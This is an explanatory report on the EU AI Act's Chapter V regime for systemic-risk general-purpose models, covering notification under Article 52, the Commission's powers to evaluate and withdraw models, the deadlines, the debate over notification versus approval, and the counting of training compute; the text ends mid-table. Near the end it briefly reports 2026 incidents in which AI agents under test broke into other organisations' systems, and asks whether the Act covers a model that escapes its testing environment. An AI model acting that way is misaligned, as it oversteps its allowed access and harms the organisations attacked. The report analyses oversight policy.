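# The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

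## What the Act requires of general-purpose models, and how notification differs from approval

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern AI systems with a particular use, such as hiring or border control. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that can do many tasks and be built into many products. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of the most capable of these, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short.

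Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce Chapter V of the Act. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, examine a model, require safeguards, have the model restricted or withdrawn, and fine the developer. The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission that the model exists, but the Act does not require the developer to wait for an answer before releasing it.

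Under a notification rule, a company must tell the authority what it is doing but can proceed without permission, while under an approval rule it cannot release a product until the authority agrees. The EU regime appears to be a notification regime, but a company may still act as if it needed approval because it knows the Commission can later take its model off the market. How strict the regime is therefore depends on more than whether it formally requires approval.

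### Models, providers and the market

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the official consolidated text of July 2026, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. "Significant generality" is hard to measure, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines add a computing threshold. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, according to the Commission notice in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

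A model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system that people can use, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. The duties in Chapter V apply to models, while the Act's better-known rules on "high-risk" AI apply to systems.

Under the Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of products that use the model. The threshold for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced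 models improve, and a harm that much weaker models could cause just as easily arguably falls outside the definition, however severe it is. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission can add other models by decision.

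The provider is the company, person, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not users pay, and whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This happens once for each model and is what people usually call its release.

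A company that builds its model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU has also placed the model on the market, even if it never offers the model separately. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI and maintains a guide to the Act, bases this on Recital 97 in the law's preamble. The Institute thinks the same reasoning could apply to a provider that supplies its model only outside the EU, to a customer that then builds it into a product for the EU market, but says this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

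The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity. Article 3 defines it as a function of the Commission, and the Act's references to the AI Office count as references to the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. AI Office staff monitor providers, run evaluations and hold talks with companies, while the Commission makes the binding decisions. National authorities, which supervise most other AI products, can ask the Commission to use its powers over a general-purpose model but cannot use them themselves. A decision to withdraw a model would therefore come from the EU's political executive rather than an independent regulator.

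### The duties

Articles 53 to 55 set out the duties, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them with the latest amendments marked. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to give this to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders who have reserved their works, publish a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template, and cooperate with the authorities. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Article 55 adds duties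 for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and do not need a representative if they publish the model's parameters and related information and the model does not fall in the systemic-risk category. Any provider may rely on the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that it complies. A provider that neither follows the code nor meets a European standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

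None of the duties in Articles 53 to 55 requires a provider to get an official's approval for its model. The articles specify what a provider must do in more detail than when it must do it. The only duty they expressly tie to the time before release is appointing a representative, which the provider does by signing a mandate, without any official's consent. Most of the other duties produce files that the provider keeps until somebody asks for them. Risk assessment comes closest to a check before release, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its placing on the market, but the provider carries it out itself.

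### From publication to permission

Lawmakers who want some control over the release of AI models can choose from roughly five kinds of rule. These differ in whether a developer that has so far done everything the law requires may put its model on the market if the authority does nothing.

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish or report | Publish safety information, or report dangers and incidents | The release goes ahead |
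| Notify and proceed | Tell the authority about the particular model | The release goes ahead |
| Notify and wait | Tell the authority, then hold the release for a fixed period | The release goes ahead when the period ends |
| Release, subject to an order to stop | Release when ready, and obey any order that follows | The model stays on the market |
| Release only with permission | Apply, and hold the release until the authority agrees | No release |

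Under a permission rule, a model cannot be released until the authority approves it. Under all other rules, it can be released if the authority does not act, so when the authority is short of staff, slow or undecided, the public bears any risk that officials have missed. Under a permission rule, the same shortage of staff keeps models off the market, which harms developers and their customers. Much of the argument over licensing AI is about which of these mistakes is worse.

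The order of the table is debatable, because whether a waiting period is stricter than a power to stop releases depends on how often officials would use the power. A waiting period delays every model but ends automatically, while a power to stop releases causes no delay until officials use it, after which the delay can last indefinitely. Laws also combine these rules. The EU regime pairs notification with a power to stop releases, and a waiting period achieves little unless the authority can object before it ends.

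If the Commission doesn't respond to a notification, that doesn't mean it has approved the model. A provider that hears nothing and releases its model must still meet every obligation in Articles 53 to 55, and the Commission can act against it a year later. An approval would at least give the provider a decision to cite in its defence. A cautious company might therefore find notification less comfortable than approval in some respects, though it can release its model sooner.

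Examples of rules that require only publishing and reporting are easiest to find in the United States. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the law in both states already requires safety frameworks, which explain how a developer evaluates catastrophic risks, and system cards, which evaluate a particular model. A US House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

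The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, goes further in the same direction. It would cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Licensed verification organisations would also assess the largest developers. But the framework only has to describe how the developer itself decides whether to deploy a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes the government as seeing a lot but acting only on large events.

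The EU regime is the best example of a system in which a provider notifies the regulator and can proceed without waiting for approval. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The article does not set a deadline for the Commission to reply or make the model's release depend on a reply.

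Fixed waiting periods are common in merger control and rare in AI law. The Act contains one outside Chapter V, in Article 60, which in its 2024 text governs companies that want to test certain high-risk systems on real people before placing them on the market. The company sends a testing plan to a national authority, and if the authority has not answered within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. In countries whose national law does not recognise tacit approval, the company must wait for an actual authorisation. The same application can therefore fall under a waiting period in one member state and a permission rule in another, and the two differ only in what happens if the authority does not answer.

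Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. American lawmakers have discussed a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would hold. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Congress in June to make independent testing compulsory for the most powerful models, and to let the government stop or postpone a deployment if it carried a risk of catastrophe.

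A power to block a model is different from a requirement to approve it. If officials must act to block a model, the developer can release it when they do nothing. The Senate proposal would require approval only if it also obliged developers to hold a model back until the government cleared it, and it is unclear from the reported terms whether it does.

None of the federal proposals was close to becoming law when these reports appeared. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted people who thought only the Senate bill had a chance before 2027. A federal law could also remove some state rules, since both the Senate draft and another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override state AI laws. Bullock (2026),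 in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its sweeping override of state laws made it do more harm than good as written.

China comes closest to requiring permission for general-purpose chatbots. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing from providers whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice the filing works as permission, although the word "filing" suggests notification. Chinese companies have held back public launches until the regulator accepted the filing, so a launch waits if the regulator doesn't respond.

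### Where the Act requires an outside assessment

The AI Act contains something close to an approval rule, but it applies to certain high-risk AI systems, not to general-purpose models. The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Before placing a high-risk system on the market, the provider must demonstrate through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

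For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whether a provider needs an outside assessment depends on technical standards. A provider that has fully applied the official European standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, may choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body, an independent organisation that tests and certifies products. "Notified" here refers to a national authority's notification of the organisation, not of the product. If neither standards nor specifications exist, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, it has to use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place, and the provider then needs that authority's approval in the full sense. If the assessor never finishes, the provider has no certificate and cannot lawfully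 sell the system.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act usually does not require outside approval. In the seven areas of Annex III other than biometrics, providers assess their own systems. For products under Annex I, providers follow the procedure in existing product law, which may or may not require an outside assessor. The July 2026 amendments made clear that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire one, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

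A certificate issued by a notified body is valid for at most four years for a system under Annex III and five for one under Annex I, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it. A system needs a new assessment if its provider substantially modifies it. Chapter V has no equivalent rules for general-purpose models. A company can release even the most capable general-purpose model without an outside certificate, though a company selling facial-recognition software may need one before its first sale.

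Requiring assessment before release would also be harder for general-purpose models than for the high-risk systems in Annex III. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas of Annex III by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not require a new law. Under Chapter V, the Commission can use delegated acts to change the thresholds and criteria for systemic risk and the contents of the documentation, but not to introduce an assessment before release. The Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to do that.

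For now, the contrast is more in the law's design than in practice, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as the European Commission noted when enforcement of the other rules began. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites in its preamble delays in preparing the standards and setting up the national assessment arrangements that an approval system needs.

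### The dates

The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models has not changed. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them came a year later because of Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. That article brought Chapter V forward to August 2025 but left the Commission's investigative powers, which are in a different chapter, on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. It also brought forward the penalties chapter, except for Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models.

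For twelve months, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). These dialogues have continued since 2 August 2026, but the Office now has formal powers to enforce the duties.

Under Article 111, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline applies to each model separately, so a provider can have one model that must comply today and a slightly older one that need not comply until August 2027. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models are already subject to enforcement and to record their reasoning. The exemption probably matters less each month, since developers replace their leading models quickly and every new model falls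 under the rules from the day it is released in the EU.

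## Three readings of the regime

Officials, companies and campaigners describe the regime in Chapter V in three rather different ways. Some see it as notification followed by supervision, in which a provider tells the Commission about its model, releases it, and faces further questions only if there is a reason for them. Others see something closer to approval in practice, because the Commission's powers are so broad that a careful provider would want the AI Office's agreement before a release, even though the Act does not require it. A third group thinks the Commission learns too little before release and takes most of what it learns on trust.

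Most people who hold these views do not use the words "notification" and "approval", and some argue for only part of the position their words seem to support.

### Notification followed by supervision

Christoph (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, gives a detailed account along these lines in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written shortly before enforcement began. The paper lists three "graduated" powers that escalate in sequence. The Commission starts by formally requesting documents or answers under Article 91. If the answers are not enough, it can move to an evaluation under Article 92, in which its own staff or appointed experts examine the model directly. A "qualified alert", which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also lead to an evaluation. Under Article 93, when the Commission finds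 that a provider is breaking the rules or that a model poses a serious systemic risk, it can require changes ranging from ordinary compliance to taking the model off the market. The Commission can back up these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission may also open a structured dialogue, a formal exchange with the provider about matters such as its testing and safeguards, before it demands access to a model and again before it demands changes. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. For example, a provider whose model proved too useful to hackers might offer stricter checks on who can use it, and keep selling it. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company under investigation can promise to change its conduct and so avoid a finding that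 it broke the law.

Such a regime is attractive because it puts the burden on the models that give the Commission cause for concern. Providers can release most models at the speed they choose, and the Commission can spend its limited staff time on the rest.

The sequence is less strict than "graduated" suggests, though. The industry association CCIA Europe (2026) points out that Article 92 allows an evaluation either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission could use the second ground even if no earlier request had failed. The dialogues are also optional. The Commission could therefore skip steps if it were in a hurry, so gradual escalation depends partly on what officials choose to do.

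Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent for how this might work. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed course once they saw the Commission demand information and publish preliminary findings.

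Christoph concedes that the officials in charge of platforms had a larger staff and years of practice in competition cases. Whether harm can be undone is a more important difference for the argument about approval, because supervision after release works best for reversible harms. A platform can repair its recommendation system after a year-long investigation, but a company that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot get them back.

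The European Commission's statements mostly fit the supervision view. When it announced in August 2026 that enforcement had begun, it described what providers must document and disclose. It also launched a complaints tool for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and another for businesses that build on somebody else's model. Officials will probably use these channels mainly to hear about breaches that have already happened. The Commission did not explicitly say in the announcement that a provider may release a model without approval, so the supervision view is based more on how the Act works than on any official's assurance.

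Senior officials have since defended the regime. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October that the Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous AI agents. The EU argues that a company that fails to examine and reduce its risks can face "massive fines or even bans", according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). On this argument, companies assess their own risks, and the threat of penalties makes them do so honestly. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also favoured cooperation in a September speech to EU lawmakers. She said she would invite the main AI developers to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push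 with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said on 14 September that companies have to prove their services are safe for citizens in order to operate in the EU, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. Taken literally, that means companies need permission, but Chapter V gives nobody the job of accepting or rejecting their proof before a release. Regnier may only have meant that a provider must be able to show its compliance when the Commission asks, which is an ordinary part of supervision.

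### Approval in practice

The argument that the regime requires approval in practice rests on providers' incentives. The Commission can inspect a model in depth and exclude it from a very large market. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, so a provider cannot be sure in advance which risks officials will find unacceptable. Losing the market once customers depend on the model would usually cost more than launching a few weeks late. A prudent provider will therefore talk to the AI Office first and treat its staff's apparent satisfaction as a permit to launch.

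The argument depends on the numbers. Suppose a provider puts the chance that the Commission will make it withdraw its new model at 2%, and the loss if that happens at €1 billion. The expected loss is €20 million. If a month of talks with the AI Office would halve the chance, the talks are worth €10 million, and a provider that loses less than that from a month's delay should wait. If the chance of withdrawal is one in ten thousand, the same talks are worth only €50,000, and no large developer would delay a launch for that. These figures are invented, but the regime can work as approval only if officials are reasonably likely to use the power and talking to them beforehand makes that less likely.

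CCIA Europe's April 2026 consultation response is the obvious place to look for this argument. CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents computer, communications and internet companies. It was responding to the Commission's draft of what became Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the procedural rules for evaluations and fines, so some of its objections may not apply to the final text.

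The association offers to support the AI Office in enforcing the Act "in a proportionate and innovation-friendly manner", but objects to much of the draft. It calls the proposed access to models unlimited and disproportionate, and argues that the Act gives the Commission no power to impose interim measures (urgent temporary orders) on model providers.

Many of its other complaints are about procedure. The draft gave a provider as little as 14 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings and limited the reply to 50 pages. CCIA Europe wants at least four weeks, up to two months for complex cases, and a way to waive the page limit. It also wants providers to be able to object to outside experts with ties to a competitor. It opposes the Commission choosing evaluators from the Scientific Panel, because that panel issues the warnings that can lead to an evaluation.

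The passage on closed cases best supports the idea of approval in practice. Under the draft, the Commission could reopen closed proceedings at any time, which CCIA Europe says would create "a permanent state of legal uncertainty". A company that can never be sure its case is over has more reason to stay on good terms with the officials handling it. CCIA Europe asks that reopening require significant new evidence.

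Still, CCIA Europe never says that a release needs the AI Office's approval, formally or in practice. It complains of the Commission's "broad discretion", but only over whether to redact confidential material before other parties see it. It asks for time to answer preliminary findings, access to the file and limits on old cases, all of which matter once the Commission has opened a case. An industry that believed it had to wait for permission would surely ask for a deadline for the Commission's answer, as companies get in merger control. CCIA Europe does not ask for one, so its response reads as a complaint about harsh supervision.

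The treatment of companies that did not sign the Code of Practice does not support the claim either. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent of them, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to place more trust in signatories and to send other companies more requests for information, which will require more detailed answers. This is a real incentive to sign, but a developer that refuses faces heavier scrutiny without losing its right to release models.

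In July 2025, a group of European chief executives calling themselves "AI Champions" published a letter asking the EU to pause the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems (Euronews, 2025), and to put the quality of regulation ahead of speed. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) puts the number of signatories at 46. An executive could support these requests without believing that the EU licenses models.

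The American government's objections are broader and less relevant. Caroli and Uuk say that criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration helped to delay the Code in 2025. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), Virkkunen acknowledged in autumn 2026 that Washington opposes international regulation of AI because it fears for innovation. Washington's objection is to binding rules in general, which many countries were moving away from, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) observed. The same objection would apply equally to a law that required only publication.

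Press coverage sometimes comes closer to describing a system of prior approval. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. Stan did not argue that a provider must wait for the outcome of an evaluation, but a reader who combines the article with Regnier's remark about proof could easily conclude that models now need clearance in Brussels.

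No one seems to have publicly argued for the full claim. It is an inference from several narrower complaints, but it may still be correct, since companies could behave this way without announcing it. The best evidence would be developers holding back EU launches until the AI Office had finished asking questions, much as Chinese companies have waited for their regulator to accept a filing.

The argument also has an internal difficulty, because wider Commission discretion makes a provider want more reassurance from the AI Office but less able to rely on it. The Act contains no procedure for clearing a model, so encouragement from staff would presumably not stop the Commission from acting later. The closest thing to a binding assurance is the Commission's power to accept commitments and declare the matter closed. But that power applies during the dialogue that precedes a demand for changes,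 so a provider can hardly count on it routinely before a launch.

### Too little before release

Three civil society groups took nearly the opposite view in a November 2026 open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet. The groups were The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance; CeSIA, a French AI safety centre; and Pour Demain, a think tank. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk (2026) summarises what they want in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

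The signatories believe that systemic risk changed sharply during 2026. They point to the cyberattack abilities of the latest models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, and to incidents in which AI systems attacked European computers. They want the EU to enforce the Act and the Code of Practice in full. The Commission has so far sent requests for information, and they ask it to follow these with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want EU leaders to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. They argue that European companies would gain from these measures.

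The signatories mainly object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Whether a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold depends on the provider's own count of the computing power that went into it. The provider also runs its own safety evaluations, interprets the results, and writes them up. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims such as those about computing power and evaluation results. This requires staff, and Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

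Some of the problem would remain even if providers reported honestly. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers make judgements that no test result reveals, such as what counts as "safe", when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Two companies could run the same test, get the same score and reach opposite conclusions about releasing the model, and an official who saw only the scores would not know why. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling providers which ones to make.

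CeSIA has been just as sceptical of voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026, promising shutdown mechanisms for their models. CeSIA responded that the call lacked a means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Like Christoph, these critics picture powers that escalate from asking questions to removing a model from the market. They disagree with the Commission about whether it is escalating fast enough and whether it knows enough to decide when to escalate. CCIA Europe and the open letter's signatories could both be right. A regulator can have sweeping powers on paper, which worries companies, and too few staff to use them, which worries campaigners.

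Uuk reports no demand in the letter for approval before release, but verification could lead to it. If officials check a provider's claims after launch, they may find errors too late. If the provider must delay the launch until they finish, the check becomes a form of approval, or at least a waiting period. The demands, as Uuk describes them, leave open whether the signatories would prefer checks before or after launch.

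Several members of the European Parliament are also dissatisfied, but they want different changes. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology, according to Risto Uuk. Uuk told Jahangir that Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and Brando Benifei have all talked about gaps in the law that the summer's incidents exposed. Members of the Parliament have also called for new rules on liability. Liability would make companies pay for harm after it happens, which might make them more careful before a release, but it would not give officials any say in whether the release goes ahead.

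Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, had pressed for stronger checks before the duties took effect. In March 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, he wrote to Virkkunen with other negotiators, including Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states in the final negotiations. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei and Artigas, 2025) urged her to reject any code that did not reflect the Act's core principles, and insisted that providers must assess and mitigate certain risks. Requiring providers to assess risks is weaker than requiring the Commission's approval. Any of these politicians might also favour approval, but they did not ask for it on these occasions.

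The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement by the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, went a little further on 16 November 2026. It called safety and security "absolute prerequisites for AI development and deployment". The advisers would let lower-risk uses move quickly but want stronger testing and human oversight where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it. "Prerequisites" could imply that somebody should check a model before its release, but the advisers' main recommendation for current law is to implement and enforce it effectively.

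The clearest call for something like approval is a petition from the campaign group WeMove Europe. In August 2026, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asked the EU to make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe "before they can build or release them". It also called for a temporary pause on dangerous systems until companies can satisfy independent evaluators. The proposal goes beyond requiring approval for releases because it would also cover training. The petition does not specify who would appoint the evaluators or what would count as proof.

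Aviation shows one way to answer the question of proof. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, a newsletter written after the summer's incidents, describes the EU's 1,389-page certification standard for large aircraft. Under it, any failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight, and an aircraft that does not meet the standard may not carry passengers. This suggests how much an approval rule for AI would need in order to work well, though describing the aviation system is not the same as proposing it for AI. Engineers can estimate how often a hydraulic pump fails, but nobody yet has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a new model will help someone build a weapon. An approving authority would therefore have to rely on judgement, based largely on tests the provider had run.

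### Where the readings part

This disagreement is partly about values, particularly how much delay is worth accepting for the sake of safety, but much of it depends on five questions of law and fact.

**What must a provider file, and when?** Officials have time to object if they receive a serious account of a model's risks some weeks before its launch. If they receive only a bare notice, or get the full account on launch day, they can mostly just react. The regime can therefore amount to approval in practice only if providers must file the full account weeks before launch. The open letter's complaint is more pressing if they don't have to.

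To find things out for itself, the Commission needs both legal access to companies and people who can understand what they see. The law may entitle it to see nearly everything inside a company, as CCIA Europe fears. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. This would let officials see a model well before its release, but a team without a veto would still not be an approval authority.

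**Can the Commission stop a release?** The powers in Article 93 clearly cover a model already on sale. It is less clear whether they cover one due to launch next week and, if so, how quickly the Commission could act. If acting took a year, a provider would have little reason to delay a launch until regulators were comfortable with it.

The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' systems, made it urgent to settle whether the AI Office's powers cover unreleased models. The EU is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. The answer also matters to people who want companies to need approval before releasing a model, because that requirement would not address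 harm the model caused during testing.

**Which way are the rules moving?** *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI. Virkkunen, however, maintains that the existing Act is enough. According to Uuk, The New York Times found that month that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, because doing so could do economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

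## When a provider must notify the Commission, and what the notice sets in motion

The first document a provider must send the Commission about a systemic-risk model is the notice under Article 52. It can arrive months before the model's release, which would give officials time to object, but it contains little more than an estimate of the computing power needed for training.

### Which models are in the class

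The systemic-risk class includes models with high-impact capabilities and any model the Commission designates as having equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

The 10²⁵ threshold uses training compute, the number of operations that training takes, as a stand-in for capability because nobody can directly measure whether a model matches the most advanced ones before it exists. *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market.

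Taken literally, Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of every model with high-impact capabilities, including one that reached them with less compute than the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a notice is for now required only when a model passes the threshold or a provider heavily modifies a model already classed as having systemic risk. Under this reading, a provider that trained a model as capable as the leading ones with 8 × 10²⁴ operations would not have to notify, although the model might still belong to the class and carry the duties of Article 55. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

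### When the clock starts

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks at most, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A provider that knows its model will meet the systemic-risk threshold cannot wait until the model reaches it to notify the Commission.

Developers can usually tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold because they reserve chips long in advance, as lawmakers noted in recital 112, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Since this planning happens before the main training run, the European Commission's guidelines say that it expects providers to estimate total training compute before that run starts and to notify if the estimate is over the threshold. It is enough that a provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass.

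Suppose a provider plans a language model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which are words or pieces of words. Training a standard model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to run the token through the model, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is

C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

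or 3.6 times the threshold. If the provider's chips perform 10²⁴ operations a day, training lasts 36 days and reaches the threshold at the end of day 10.

Suppose the provider settles on this plan on 1 March and starts training on 1 April. The provider knows from the plan that the model will reach the threshold, so the notice is due by 15 March, more than two weeks before training begins. If only the actual crossing counted, the notice would be due by 24 April, two weeks after the model reached the threshold on 10 April. Training ends on 6 May, and the provider would normally then spend weeks or months refining and testing the model before releasing it.

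It is debatable when a provider knows how big a planned model will be. Companies shrink their training runs or lose access to chips, so one that has only sketched out a model in March can fairly claim not to know. It probably can't claim this once the main run starts, since it should have made its estimate by then. Even a provider that was slow to commit would therefore have to notify the Commission by 15 April.

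The notice can also come before the duties it relates to. The European Commission considers that a provider must comply with the duties for systemic-risk models from the moment the model meets the condition in Article 51, presumably 10 April in this example. But the Commission also treats the start of the main training run as the start of the model's "lifecycle", the period over which the provider must keep assessing risks, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the ten days in between.

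Some notices will come after a model's release, because the European Commission expects providers to keep counting operations throughout the model's lifecycle, even if they start below the threshold. A provider that plans to use 8 × 10²⁴ operations is under the threshold and need not notify. If it later decides to use another 3 × 10²⁴ to improve the model, which might already have millions of users, the total becomes 1.1 × 10²⁵ and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision.

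The broad view of a model's lifecycle also benefits providers. Everything a provider develops from the same large training run counts as the same model, before or after release. A company that releases several improved versions from one run over a year would therefore presumably owe a single notice. Under an approval system, regulators would have to decide whether each version needed a new approval, much as a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment.

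Providers that were already training or planning such models when the duties began had until 16 August 2025 to notify the Commission. The Commission could not yet fine providers that missed the deadline, but it could already decide which models counted as having systemic risk.

### How to count the compute

Under the European Commission's general rule, a provider counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

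| What the provider used the compute for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
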